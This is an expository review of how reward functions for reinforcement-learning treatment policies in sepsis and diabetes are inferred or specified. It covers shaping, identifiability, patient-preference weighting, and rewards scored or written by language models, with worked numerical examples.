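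Potential-based shaping can make a reward look like the opposite of what doctors want. Take the three blood sugar levels from the diabetes study, and suppose that doctors value only normal blood sugar. Each visit that ends at the normal level earns 1 and every other visit earns 0. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the potential Φ be 0 for normal, 5 for medium and 10 for severe. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward gives this table:

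| From | To normal | To medium | To severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Medium | −4 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Severe | −9 | −5.5 | −1 |

For example, moving from medium to normal earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4, and moving from medium to severe earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. The highest number in every row is for moving to severe. If this table described the doctors' aims, they would be trying to make their patients worse.

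Yet the best policy is the same as before. Suppose that drug X takes a medium patient to the normal level for good, and that drug Y takes the patient to the severe level for good. Under the original reward, X earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and Y earns 0. Under the shaped reward, the totals are

X: −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, and Y: 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −5.

Y earns 4 at once but loses 1 at every later visit. The totals for X and Y are both 5 lower than before, because the patient starts at the medium level, which has a potential of 5. The gap between them is still 10, so doctors who follow the Boltzmann model would prescribe each drug at the same rate under both rewards.

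Researchers who want to interpret an inferred reward would do better to compare the Q-values of different treatments in the same state, because shaping shifts them all by the same amount and so leaves their differences unchanged. But those differences only measure how strongly doctors prefer one treatment to another, which is close to what the prescriptions already showed.

### Using the reward in the same hospital

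The true reward may not matter if every candidate reward leads to the same treatment. In the diabetes example, both rewards recommend drug X. Skalse and colleagues note that for most of the kinds of data they study, the ambiguity does no harm if researchers only want the best policy for the environment the data came from.

This is correct, but researchers could then do without the reward. Under the Boltzmann model, the best treatment in each state is the one doctors choose most often, so with unlimited data researchers could find it by counting, as in Matsson and colleagues' majority policy. An inferred reward could still suggest what to do in states where the records contain few decisions, or in a new setting.

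### Moving to another hospital

The ambiguity can do harm in a new setting, however. Suppose 70% of patients are stable after some treatment and 30% are in shock, and the true reward is 1 for stable and 0 for shock, so the average reward is 0.7. A reward of −2 for stable and 7 for shock also averages 0.7, so doctors would act the same under either. At a second hospital, where 90% of patients become stable after the treatment, the average rises to 0.9 under the true reward but falls to −1.1 under the other.

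Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between two settings, one can pick any average reward for the second setting and find a reward function that produces it while fitting the first setting perfectly. Their theorem covers all data that can be computed from Q-values, including unlimited records of doctors' choices.

The theorem depends on letting the reward vary with the patient's next state. If researchers instead assign one number to each combination of state and treatment, they can't shift reward between next states. But shaping can still cause problems, because that number then has to average over the treatment's results at the first hospital.

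Suppose that drugs X and Y each take some medium patients to the normal level and the rest to the severe level, where they stay. X works better than Y at both hospitals, though its lead is smaller at the second:

| | X, first hospital | Y, first hospital | X, second hospital | Y, second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of reaching the normal level | 80% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Total under the original reward | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
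| Total under the shaped reward, one number per move | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total under the shaped reward, one number per treatment | 3 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The last row uses the first hospital's average rewards as immediate rewards, −2.4 for X and 0.8 for Y. Optimizing them reproduces the first hospital's choices exactly but selects the worse drug at the second hospital. The shaped reward in the row above avoids this problem because it assigns a value to each move between levels, and those values don't change when the drugs' success rates do.

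*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that when the reward depends on the state and treatment, the doctors' policy leaves one free number for each state. The paper assumes a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which people also value some variety in their actions. A sepsis model with 750 states and 25 treatments has 18,750 reward values. The 25 treatment probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only 24 independent numbers per state, or 18,000 in all. The remaining 750 reward values, one per state, can be anything.

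### Wrong models of the doctor

These results assume that researchers know the formula connecting doctors' rewards to their choices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that any such formula will be wrong to some extent, because the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complicated to capture exactly. It therefore matters whether a small error in the formula causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors, though better models reduced them.

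Freedman and colleagues found that a mistake about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic when inferring a reward from their choices. This could easily happen with hospital records. If a pharmacy ran out of a drug but researchers counted it as available, they would treat every patient who didn't get it as evidence that doctors thought it was worse.

Exponential discounting, the usual form, may also be wrong. Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ, which can make them change their minds. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after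 that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so the person joins. When it is time to exercise, going ahead is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising.

We generally can't learn enough about the reward from the choices of people who discount like this to identify the right policy, even in the same setting. So the argument that ambiguity is harmless depends on how doctors discount. It isn't obvious that they discount their patients' health this way. But patients also influence treatment, and someone who agrees to a drug and then stops taking it when the side effects begin looks a lot like the gym member.

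### Separating aims from errors

A more general problem is that a doctor's choices depend on both what the doctor wants and how well the doctor pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns wants into choices a planner, and point out that any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is unknown. A doctor who raises a patient's dangerously low blood pressure may want the patient to live and choose treatments well. A doctor who wants the patient to die, but always picks the treatment that serves this aim worst, could give the same orders. Watching both doctors in more hospitals wouldn't reveal which is which, because they would make the same choices everywhere.

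One might hope to rule out the second explanation because it seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any pair that reproduces the doctor's policy can't be much simpler than the policy itself, and three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

- a reward of 0 for everything, and a planner that produces the doctor's policy whatever the reward is
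- a reward of 1 for whatever the doctor does in each state, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for whatever the doctor does, and a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward

A realistic explanation of a doctor's choices is probably longer, because it also has to describe the doctor's particular biases. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little extra code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a doctor's real aims from their opposite.

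Part of this argument is informal, and the lengths of the explanations depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. The absurd cases also matter little in medicine, because nearly everyone is willing to assume that doctors want their patients to live. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise, which observation can't supply, a normative assumption.

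That assumption doesn't settle more ordinary disagreements. Suppose that doctors choose treatment B over treatment A. They may know the true results of both and put u at 0.5. Or they may put u at 0.8 but believe that only 74% of patients survive on A, when 80% do. If they are right that 70% of A's survivors recover fully, they would then score A at 0.70 and B at 0.73. The records would look the same in both cases, but B is the right treatment for the doctors' aims in the first case and A is in the second.

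If researchers assume that doctors choose optimally, they have to accept the first explanation and conclude that the doctors' policy can't be improved. Riachi and colleagues object that learning a reward this way defeats the purpose of looking for better treatment. If researchers allow for mistakes, they have to assume something about the pattern of those mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model, worse treatments are always less common, so researchers can use it to correct for the mistakes of a careless minority but not for a false belief shared by the majority.

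Riachi and colleagues also suggest learning only from patients who did well, but they warn that this may leave mostly the milder cases. They still see inverse reinforcement learning as a useful starting point. They argue that a new policy has to stay fairly close to the doctors' policy, so its reward should be close to the inferred one. I don't think this follows, because very different rewards can produce nearly the same policy, as Yu and colleagues' inferred weights and equal weights did.

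### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied a similar problem, called dynamic discrete choice, in which people repeatedly choose among a few options. John Rust's best-known example, from 1987, is a bus company manager deciding when to replace engines. In 1994, Rust showed that researchers can't identify people's utilities (the economists' term for rewards) from such choices without further assumptions. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that it is enough to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on each choice, and the utility of one option in every state.

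Cao and colleagues found that one number per state is missing, and fixing one option's utility in every state supplies it. Researchers often set that utility to 0. In a sepsis model, "no treatment" would be the natural option to fix, but a reward of 0 in every state would mean that four untreated hours in septic shock are no worse in themselves than four in good health. This wouldn't affect predictions for the same hospital, but it could easily change which treatments are optimal under the reward elsewhere.

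In 2024, Ashesh Rambachan worked out when data on choices and outcomes can show that people's predictions are wrong, even though their preferences are unknown. Researchers have to name a feature that may affect the risk of an outcome but not how much that outcome matters. Suppose doctors give a drug that prevents blood clots to patients with a 5% risk of a clot and withhold it from others with a 20% risk. If the drug works equally well in both groups, the risk of bleeding is the same, and neither a clot nor a bleed is worse for one group than for the other, no tradeoff between clots and bleeding can justify both choices.

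This seems to me a more promising use of hospital records than trying to recover the whole reward, because it can find choices that are mistakes for every reasonable u without knowing u. Researchers would still have to estimate how patients would have fared under the treatment they didn't get, which is difficult when sicker patients get different care.

### What narrows the range of rewards

Knowing how much doctors discount future rewards would help narrow down which rewards fit their choices. Suppose a doctor accepts a side effect with a reward of −1 now in return for a benefit ten steps later. The benefit must be worth at least 2.9 to the doctor if the discount factor γ is 0.9, but only 1.1 if γ is 0.99. Nobody records a doctor's discount factor, so researchers usually choose γ themselves, and some of what they infer about the doctor's values depends on that choice.

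Observing the same people in several environments can rule out many more rewards. In the example of drugs X and Y, doctors at the second hospital who shared the first hospital's aims would mostly prescribe X. Their prescriptions would rule out the shaped reward with one number per treatment, because it predicts Y.

Amin and Singh show that a researcher who could design environments freely would need only a few to learn a person's reward as fully as possible. Only the reward's zero point and unit (whether the person counts in dollars or cents, for example) would remain unknown. A psychologist can do something similar by building different mazes for a mouse, but hospital researchers can't change how patients respond to drugs.

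Cao and colleagues prove that two environments that differ in the right ways, or two different discount factors, can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition on the environments in terms of shaping. If shaping the original reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward, researchers can't distinguish the new reward from the original by observing both environments.

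Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test. The unknowns are the values of each state in each environment, so there are 2n unknowns for two environments with n states. Each pair of a state and an action (here, a treatment) gives one equation. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if 2n − 1 of these equations are independent. In all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, they found the required 35 independent equations.

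Researchers can also restrict the form of the reward. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a model of a company that decides how much to invest. With 400 states and no restriction, two environments gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and the cost of investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

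Such a restriction gives a single answer even if the true reward has a different form. Yu and colleagues' seven weights, for example, left out death. Asoh and colleagues restricted the reward further, to three numbers. A correct Boltzmann model would probably have identified these numbers if the drugs differed enough in their effects, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the strange result for medium blood sugar.

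### Hospitals as different environments

The theorems require doctors in every environment to have the same reward. Large databases cover hundreds of hospitals, which researchers could treat as separate environments, but Riachi and colleagues suggest that doctors' preferences may differ between hospitals. If one hospital uses more vasopressors than another, researchers would have to decide whether its doctors want something different or its patients respond differently. The method works only if they already know that the doctors' aims are the same.

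The hospitals' transition probabilities also have to differ. Drugs work in much the same way everywhere, so the real differences are probably small, and many of the apparent ones may come from unrecorded differences in how sick the patients were. Cao and colleagues warn that if two environments barely meet their condition, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

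Rolland and colleagues calculate how accurate the estimates must be to be sure that the condition holds. Under their general bound, it would take about 360 million observations to reduce the error to 0.1 with 95% confidence in a model with 750 states and 25 treatments. MIMIC-IV would provide roughly a million four-hour steps if its intensive care stays averaged 13 steps each. The bound is a worst case, so a real study might need far fewer observations, but the gap is very large.

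They also prove that the reward is never identifiable, with any number of experts, if the state includes something that changes independently of the treatment and of everything else in the state. A patient's sex and age fit this description, and sepsis models commonly include age. Researchers could add any number to the reward for all patients of a given age, whatever happened to them, and no treatment would affect the added amount. This particular ambiguity therefore can't change which treatment is best.

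Rolland and colleagues also show that researchers may not need to identify the reward fully to use it elsewhere. In a simulated task where wind pushed the agent around a grid, data from four experts in different wind conditions did not fully identify the reward, but were enough to find the best policy for any other wind. Hospitals would still have to share aims for this to work.

A single hospital that changes over time may be a better source of evidence. When a new drug becomes available, or a guideline begins to allow an old one for more patients, many of the same doctors have new options but presumably the same aims. Rolland and colleagues mention the general case of an expert who adapts as the environment changes. The theory assumes that the expert already knows how the new environment works, but doctors take time to learn what a new drug does, so their early prescriptions may reflect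 their doubts about it as much as what they want for their patients.

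## Getting the values from patients, doctors and clinical notes

Researchers can ask people about their values instead of guessing them from treatment choices. Health economists have long done this to help decide which treatments are worth paying for. More recently, researchers have had people compare whole patient histories, or have used language models to extract judgements from doctors' notes.

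### Putting a number on a state of health

A health-state utility is a number that rates how good a state of health is, usually on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. The u in the example of treatments A and B is a health-state utility. Researchers often measure utilities with the standard gamble or the time trade-off.

*The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement* describes the standard gamble. A person chooses between living with a disability for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health, with probability p, or kills them immediately. The interviewer varies p until the two options seem equally good to the person, and that value of p is the utility they assign to living with the disability.

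In a *time trade-off*, people choose between a fixed time with the disability and a shorter time in full health. The fixed time is most commonly ten years, according to *The time horizon matters*. If six healthy years seem as good to them as ten years with the disability, the utility is 6/10, or 0.60.

The standard gamble closely matches the choice between A and B. In the example with a threshold of 0.64, switching 100 patients from A to B means 16.6 fewer survivors with a disability, 10.6 more full recoveries and 6 more deaths. In effect, B replaces 16.6 disabilities with a gamble that has a 64% chance of full recovery (10.6/16.6) and a 36% chance of death. People who would refuse that gamble should prefer A.

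If the same person gave both answers above, the standard gamble (0.75) would favour A and the time trade-off (0.60) would favour B. Such disagreements are common. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured three health states with both methods and found significant differences for all three. The differences were no longer significant after they corrected for loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains), distorted perceptions of probability, and the way the value of extra years changes with the length of life.

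This suggests that the two methods may measure the same underlying thing. But researchers who apply the corrections have to decide which influences are mistakes. Misjudging a probability is surely a mistake, but an unusually strong dislike of risking death may be part of what a person wants.

The time trade-off also depends on how much people discount future years. Suppose the person in the example values each year at 95% of the year before. Six healthy years are then worth (1 − 0.95⁶) / (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 0.66 of ten healthy years, so the utility rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and A becomes the better option. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale* warns that using uncorrected time trade-off values can discount the future twice. A reward that combined the uncorrected 0.60 with a discount factor γ would do this.

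Small differences in the question can also change the values. In one version, people imagine some years in full health before the illness begins. *The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation* reports an average utility of 0.35 with ten such years and 0.43 with five. The evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.049), and only one of the ten health states differed significantly on its own. Versteegh, Attema and colleagues (2013) found in *Time to tweak the TTO* that the relative importance of different aspects of health changed with how long the state lasted. Researchers haven't agreed on a standard design, and Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) conclude in *Time trade-off* that values from different studies aren't comparable.

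A researcher who uses measured utilities instead of choosing u must still decide which question to ask, whom to ask and which corrections to apply. Utilities also describe states that last for years, so a researcher could use them to value a lasting disability when training a sepsis policy, but not four hours of low blood pressure.

### Whose values count

If members of the public put u at 0.5 and people who live with the disability put it at 0.8, researchers have to decide whose value to use.

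Health agencies disagree about whose values to use. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* reports that the British and Dutch agencies recommend the public's values, while a Swedish agency prefers patients'. Supporters of public values argue that the public pays for most health care. Supporters of patients' values reply that health care exists to improve patients' health, and that patients know their condition while others can only imagine it.

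People often adapt to a disability, but the public may overlook this. *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* explains that someone who imagines using a wheelchair tends to think about the shock of losing the ability to walk rather than ordinary life years later. However, *Do chronic disease patients value generic health states differently* describes conflicting evidence on whether patients value health states differently from other people.

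The argument for using the public's values because the public pays is strongest when treating one patient uses up something another patient needs, such as a donor liver. It is weak when a doctor is choosing between two equally expensive treatments for one person, where the patient's own values seem the right ones to use. But patients have to choose before they have had time to adapt. Someone might honestly put u at 0.5 today and at 0.8 in three years, and the two values would lead to different treatments. Many patients in septic shock can't give a value at all.

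Doctors are easier to ask than patients, and the physicians mentioned earlier who valued the ten sepsis states had presumably treated many such patients. But intensive care doctors rarely follow survivors for years, so they may not have seen enough to judge how good life with a disability is.

### Putting each patient's preferences into the treatment rule

A single u for everyone can't suit patients who want different things. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012) shows that a rule based on a combined outcome can perform poorly when the combination doesn't match what patients want. In *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2018), Butler, Laber and colleagues therefore estimated a separate weight for each patient. They used a questionnaire because they thought it unrealistic to ask untrained patients for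 the weight itself.

Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, a lecture partly by one of the method's inventors, set out the details. Each patient has an unobserved preference h, and the value of a result is

U = Φ(h) × Y + (1 − Φ(h)) × Z

where Y and Z score two outcomes, such as symptom control and freedom from side effects. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any h into a weight between 0 and 1. The method then works as follows:

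1. Patients answer yes-or-no questions about their attitudes.
2. A statistical model assumes that the log-odds of a "yes" to each question rise or fall in a straight line with h. From the pattern of answers, it estimates each patient's h.
3. Two further models predict Y and Z under each treatment for patients with given characteristics.
4. The rule picks the treatment with the higher predicted U.

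Suppose a drug improves symptoms by 6 points more than the alternative but is 4 points worse on side effects. The drug has the higher U if 6Φ(h) > 4(1 − Φ(h)), or Φ(h) > 0.4. A patient with h = 0.5 has a weight Φ(h) of 0.69 and gets the drug, while a patient with h = −0.5 has a weight of 0.31 and gets the alternative.

Butler and colleagues proved that with enough patients and enough questions, the rule does as well as one given everyone's true preference. They also proved that a weighted average can represent any sensible preference between two treatments. This second result doesn't extend to choices among more than two. In the earlier table of four treatments, the balanced one was not best under any weighted average.

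The researchers tested the method on the schizophrenia trial described earlier, comparing perphenazine with the newer drugs as a group. They took patients' preferences from nine questions in a survey of attitudes to medication. The newer drugs did better on symptoms, while perphenazine tended to do better on side effects. The treatment rule based on how patients weighed these two outcomes fell in between.

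The questionnaire can show that one patient minds side effects more than another, but not how many points of symptom relief either would give up to avoid them. Researchers fill this gap by assuming a distribution for h. If they assume a standard normal distribution, a common choice, the weights Φ(h) are spread evenly from 0 to 1 before anyone answers a question. About 60% of patients would then have a weight above 0.4 and get the drug in the example. A different assumption would change that share even if patients' preferences stayed the same.

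Other researchers have estimated the weights from doctors' decisions instead. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* treats those decisions as a noisy substitute for patients' preferences, assuming that doctors try to do what each patient would want. In one of Kosorok and colleagues' simulations, with 100 patients and doctors who chose correctly 60% of the time, the estimated rule scored 1.75 out of a possible 1.90, slightly below the 1.77 scored by a rule that ignored one outcome. When doctors chose correctly 80% of the time, the estimated rule scored 1.88. Mistakes that many doctors share would still bias the weights.

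Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, extended the approach to treatment in several stages, with more than two options and preferences that change. In their example, a student with epilepsy who lives in a city might give up driving for a drug that leaves the mind clearer, then reverse that decision after moving to the suburbs. Patients fill in a questionnaire at each stage, and the program works backwards from the last stage, as in the Bellman equation. They have tested the method only on simulated patients, and it would need questionnaires that hospital records seldom contain.

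### Comparing one patient's course with another's

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. Researchers can show raters the courses of two patients, ask which went better, and look for a reward that explains the answers. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards of the two courses. If the totals are 2 and 1, raters should prefer the first course 73% of the time, or half the time if the totals are equal.

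Suppose that raters prefer full recovery to a disability in 88% of comparisons, and the disability to death in 95%. The log-odds are 1.99 and 2.94, so the disability lies 2.94 / (1.99 + 2.94) of the way from death to full recovery, and u is 0.60. But hardly anyone would choose the disability over full recovery, so the 12% of choices that favoured it were probably careless, and this estimate of u mostly reflects that carelessness. Comparisons reveal more about raters' values when each course has an advantage, as when a quick recovery with a lasting weakness is compared with a complete recovery after two months on a ventilator. The raters now make the value judgement, but the estimate also depends on which pairs they see and what researchers assume about their errors.

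Raters also differ in how much they know. *Learning from Disagreement* gives the example of two clinicians who each reject an AI system's recommendation of the same diabetes drug. One is a novice who doesn't know the drug, and the other is an experienced doctor who has noticed that the patient's potassium is high. The paper proposes estimating each clinician's competence separately from the preferences. This makes sense for mistakes of fact, but someone then has to decide which disagreements reflect competence and which reflect values.

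### Scores from discharge summaries

Comparing thousands of patients by hand would take a lot of work. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) instead used the summaries that doctors write when patients leave hospital. Their data covered 25,370 intensive care stays with sepsis in MIMIC-IV, each from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after. They divided this period into four-hour steps and used the usual 25 treatment combinations.

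A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and gave the patient's course a score:

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Died after a sudden or early collapse, possibly avoidable |
| 2 | Died after a long or unavoidable decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting damage, or close to the end of life |
| 4 | Survived and partly recovered |
| 5 | Survived and recovered well |

The model also gave each summary a relevance from 0 to 1, for how much it revealed about the treatment of sepsis. Tan and colleagues then paired higher-scoring patients with lower-scoring ones and trained a neural network to give the higher-scoring patient the larger total reward. For patients i and j with scores yᵢ > yⱼ and relevance ηᵢ and ηⱼ, the training minimizes

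(yᵢ − yⱼ) ηᵢ ηⱼ × log[1 + exp(m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ))], where m = m₀ + α(yᵢ − yⱼ)

plus a small penalty that keeps the rewards from growing too large. Without m and the factors in front, this is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability. The margin m pushes the two totals further apart when the scores are further apart. A pair with scores of 5 and 3 and relevance of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a weight of 2 × 0.72 = 1.44, twice the weight of a similar pair with scores of 5 and 4.

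#### The values in the five-point scale

Most of the value judgement is in the scale, which Tan and colleagues wrote into the language model's instructions. The formula gives every one-point step the same weight, so the difference between dying (2) and surviving with severe damage (3) counts as much as the difference between a partial recovery (4) and a good one (5).

The scale also puts a sudden death below a slow one, which is debatable because some people would rather die quickly than after weeks of failed treatment. The reason seems to be that score 1 includes deaths that better care might have prevented, which is a judgement about the care rather than about which death is worse for the patient.

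A patient who leaves hospital for a hospice usually gets a 3, higher than any death. Yet one of the outcomes Tan and colleagues later use to test the reward scores hospice and death in hospital both as 0. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to different judgments about patients like the one with advanced cancer who wanted only pain relief.

#### Agreement with clinicians

Three clinicians, all of them co-authors, scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences much more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 between clinicians. The model and a clinician gave exactly the same score 72% of the time, compared with 74% for two clinicians. Agreement on relevance was weaker,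 at 0.661 and 0.684 respectively.

This is good evidence that the model can replace a clinician in applying the scale. It provides little evidence about whether the scale is right, because everyone had to use it, and a patient who thought that 3 was worse than 2 had no way to say so.

The scores also depend on summaries that the treating doctors write after they know how the patient did, so a good outcome may make the same early decisions look wiser. A summary covers the whole hospital stay, while the reward covers at most 72 hours. If a patient recovers from sepsis in two days and has a stroke in the third week, the stroke lowers the score, and this counts against the fluids given on the first day. The relevance weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

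Copied text is another concern with using notes. Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* that clinical notes contain a lot of text carried forward from earlier notes or filled in from templates. They used notes to describe the patient's state, not to build a reward, and their policies scored higher after they removed the repeated text. Discharge summaries may also contain copied passages, which don't express new judgements.

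#### What the learned reward measures

Tan and colleagues compared each patient's total reward with several outcomes, and did the same for three rewards that researchers commonly write by hand. The table gives rank correlations:

| Reward | Days without organ support, first week | Time to end of shock | Death in hospital | Vasopressor dose | Discharge destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
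| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.48 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Learned from shuffled scores | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The learned reward has the strongest correlation with every measure except death. A strong correlation with discharge destination is expected, because the language model's instructions explain how to use the destination when choosing a score. The near-zero correlations in the last row show that the training procedure doesn't produce correlations like these from meaningless scores.

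The reward based on NEWS2 is a weak baseline. NEWS2 is a warning score from 0 to 20 based on vital signs, and the reward subtracts a twentieth of it at each step. At the end, the reward subtracts 1 if the patient died and adds nothing if the patient survived. Four steps with a score of 5 therefore lower the total reward as much as a death does.

The learned reward's rank correlation with death was 0.57, close to the strongest possible. About 15.3% of the patients died, which limits the correlation to √(3 × 0.153 × 0.847) = 0.62 for a reward that differs for every patient. By the same formula, a randomly chosen survivor would have a higher total reward than a randomly chosen patient who died about 96% of the time. The limit and the 96% are new calculations from the published figures, and they assume that patients in the test set died at the same rate as the rest.

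That is surprisingly accurate for a reward whose inputs stop 48 hours after diagnosis, before many of the deaths occurred. The total adds up a reward for each recorded step, so it may be accurate partly because the number of steps is related to the outcome, but Tan and colleagues don't report testing this. Either way, the reward seems to be largely a prediction of survival, much like the death-risk reward described earlier.

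The network's predictions can be a poor guide to treatment because its inputs include the doses that doctors gave, and sicker patients get higher doses and lower rewards. The network can learn that vasopressors lower the reward even where they help. For patients with a SOFA score under 5, higher doses of either treatment always lowered the reward, which may well be right. For patients with scores above 15, moderate doses gave a higher reward than minimal ones, so the network hasn't learned that all treatment is bad.

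Another problem is that, after training, Tan and colleagues passed each step's reward through tanh to keep it between −1 and 1. This preserves the order of single steps but can change the order of totals. Ignoring scaling, a patient with rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher total than one with 1.4 and 1.4. After tanh, the totals are 1.00 and 1.77, so the order reverses.

#### Policies trained on the reward

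Tan and colleagues trained a policy on each reward with the same algorithm and asked whether patients did worse when doctors departed further from it. They didn't use off-policy evaluation, because policies trained on different rewards have no common reward to score them by. The table shows the change in each outcome for one standard deviation more distance from the policy, after adjustment for age, illness severity and other factors at the start:

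| Outcome | Summaries | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | Random policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds of death in hospital | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Days without organ support | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hours to end of shock | 7.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | −4.2 |
| Fluid per step (mL) | 61 | 18 | 17 | 32 | 15 |

Departing from the summary-based policy was associated with about as many deaths as departing from the survival-based one, but with slower recovery. Tan and colleagues say that these are associations, not effects of treatment, and that unmeasured differences in how sick the patients were could remain.

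Another weakness of the recovery results is that the outcomes partly measure treatment. A day counts as free of organ support only if the patient gets no vasopressor, and shock counts as over only once vasopressors have stopped. If a policy recommends low doses, the patients whose treatment differed most from it are mostly those whose doctors gave more. Those patients will have fewer support-free days, longer shock and more fluid almost by definition.

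The results for the random policy show that this matters. Patients whose treatment was further from it came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner. A random dose is on average 2 levels away from no treatment but only 1.2 levels away from the middle dose, so patients far from the random policy were largely those who got little treatment. They were probably less ill to begin with. This artefact in the random policy's result is more than half the size of the main result, so the advantage of the summary-based policy is hard to interpret.

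Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. They trained a version of the reward on the Boston variables that the Dutch records also contained, and applied it without further training. This reward correlated more strongly with support-free days (0.74) and death (−0.69). The retrained policies kept roughly the same order. Distance from the summary-based policy had a coefficient of 0.54 for death and −0.59 for support-free days, compared with 0.58 and −0.52 for the survival-based policy. But distance from the random policy was now also associated with more deaths, with a coefficient of 0.24, compared with 0.31 for the NEWS2 policy.

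The reward thus also measures how patients are doing in a second hospital. But Tan and colleagues didn't score any Dutch summaries or ask Dutch doctors and patients about the scale, so the test couldn't show whether people there would agree with it.

### Reward functions written by a language model

In *medR*, Xu and colleagues gave a language model a larger role. It receives statistics about the data, such as each measurement's average and its correlation with death, and chooses the measurements that matter most. Clinicians check the list. The model then writes the reward as a computer program with three components:

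- **Survival** scores how close each measurement is to a healthy range.
- **Confidence** gives less weight to old measurements. In the published sepsis example, a reading that is twelve hours old keeps 14% of its weight.
- **Competence** charges for treatment, with higher doses costing more.

The first two components make up a potential Φ, which also shrinks over time to discourage long stays. The reward for a step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), as in potential-based shaping, minus the penalty for the dose.

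The language model writes several candidate programs, and Xu and colleagues rank them on three measures. The first is the correlation between a patient's total reward and a combination of survival and a stable SOFA score. The second favours rewards that are higher when measurements are recent, and the third favours rewards that track improvement achieved with low doses. An algorithm discards any candidate that another beats on all three measures, then picks the remaining one closest to a hypothetical candidate with the best score on each.

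These measures contain value judgements of their own. As printed, the first measures the share of time that SOFA stays close to its starting value, so a patient whose score falls from 10 to 2 does worse on it than one who stays at 10. The instructions tell the language model to avoid measurements that stand in for treatment, yet the sepsis reward includes SOFA, which rises with the vasopressor dose.

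#### The price of a dose

In the published sepsis program, the potential can't exceed 1. The highest doses of fluid and vasopressor together lower the reward by 0.5 an hour, so two hours of full treatment lower it by as much as the difference in potential between the worst possible condition and the best.

The imbalance grows over a longer stay. Potentials cancel from step to step, so maximizing the reward means maximizing the patient's discounted final condition minus the total penalty for doses. At 72 hours, with γ = 0.99 per hour and a potential that halves every 48 hours, a perfect final condition adds only 0.99⁷² × 0.5^(72/48) = 0.17. The lowest dose of vasopressor carries a penalty of 0.0625 an hour, so giving it for the first three hours subtracts 0.19. A policy that maximized this reward over three days would therefore treat almost no one.

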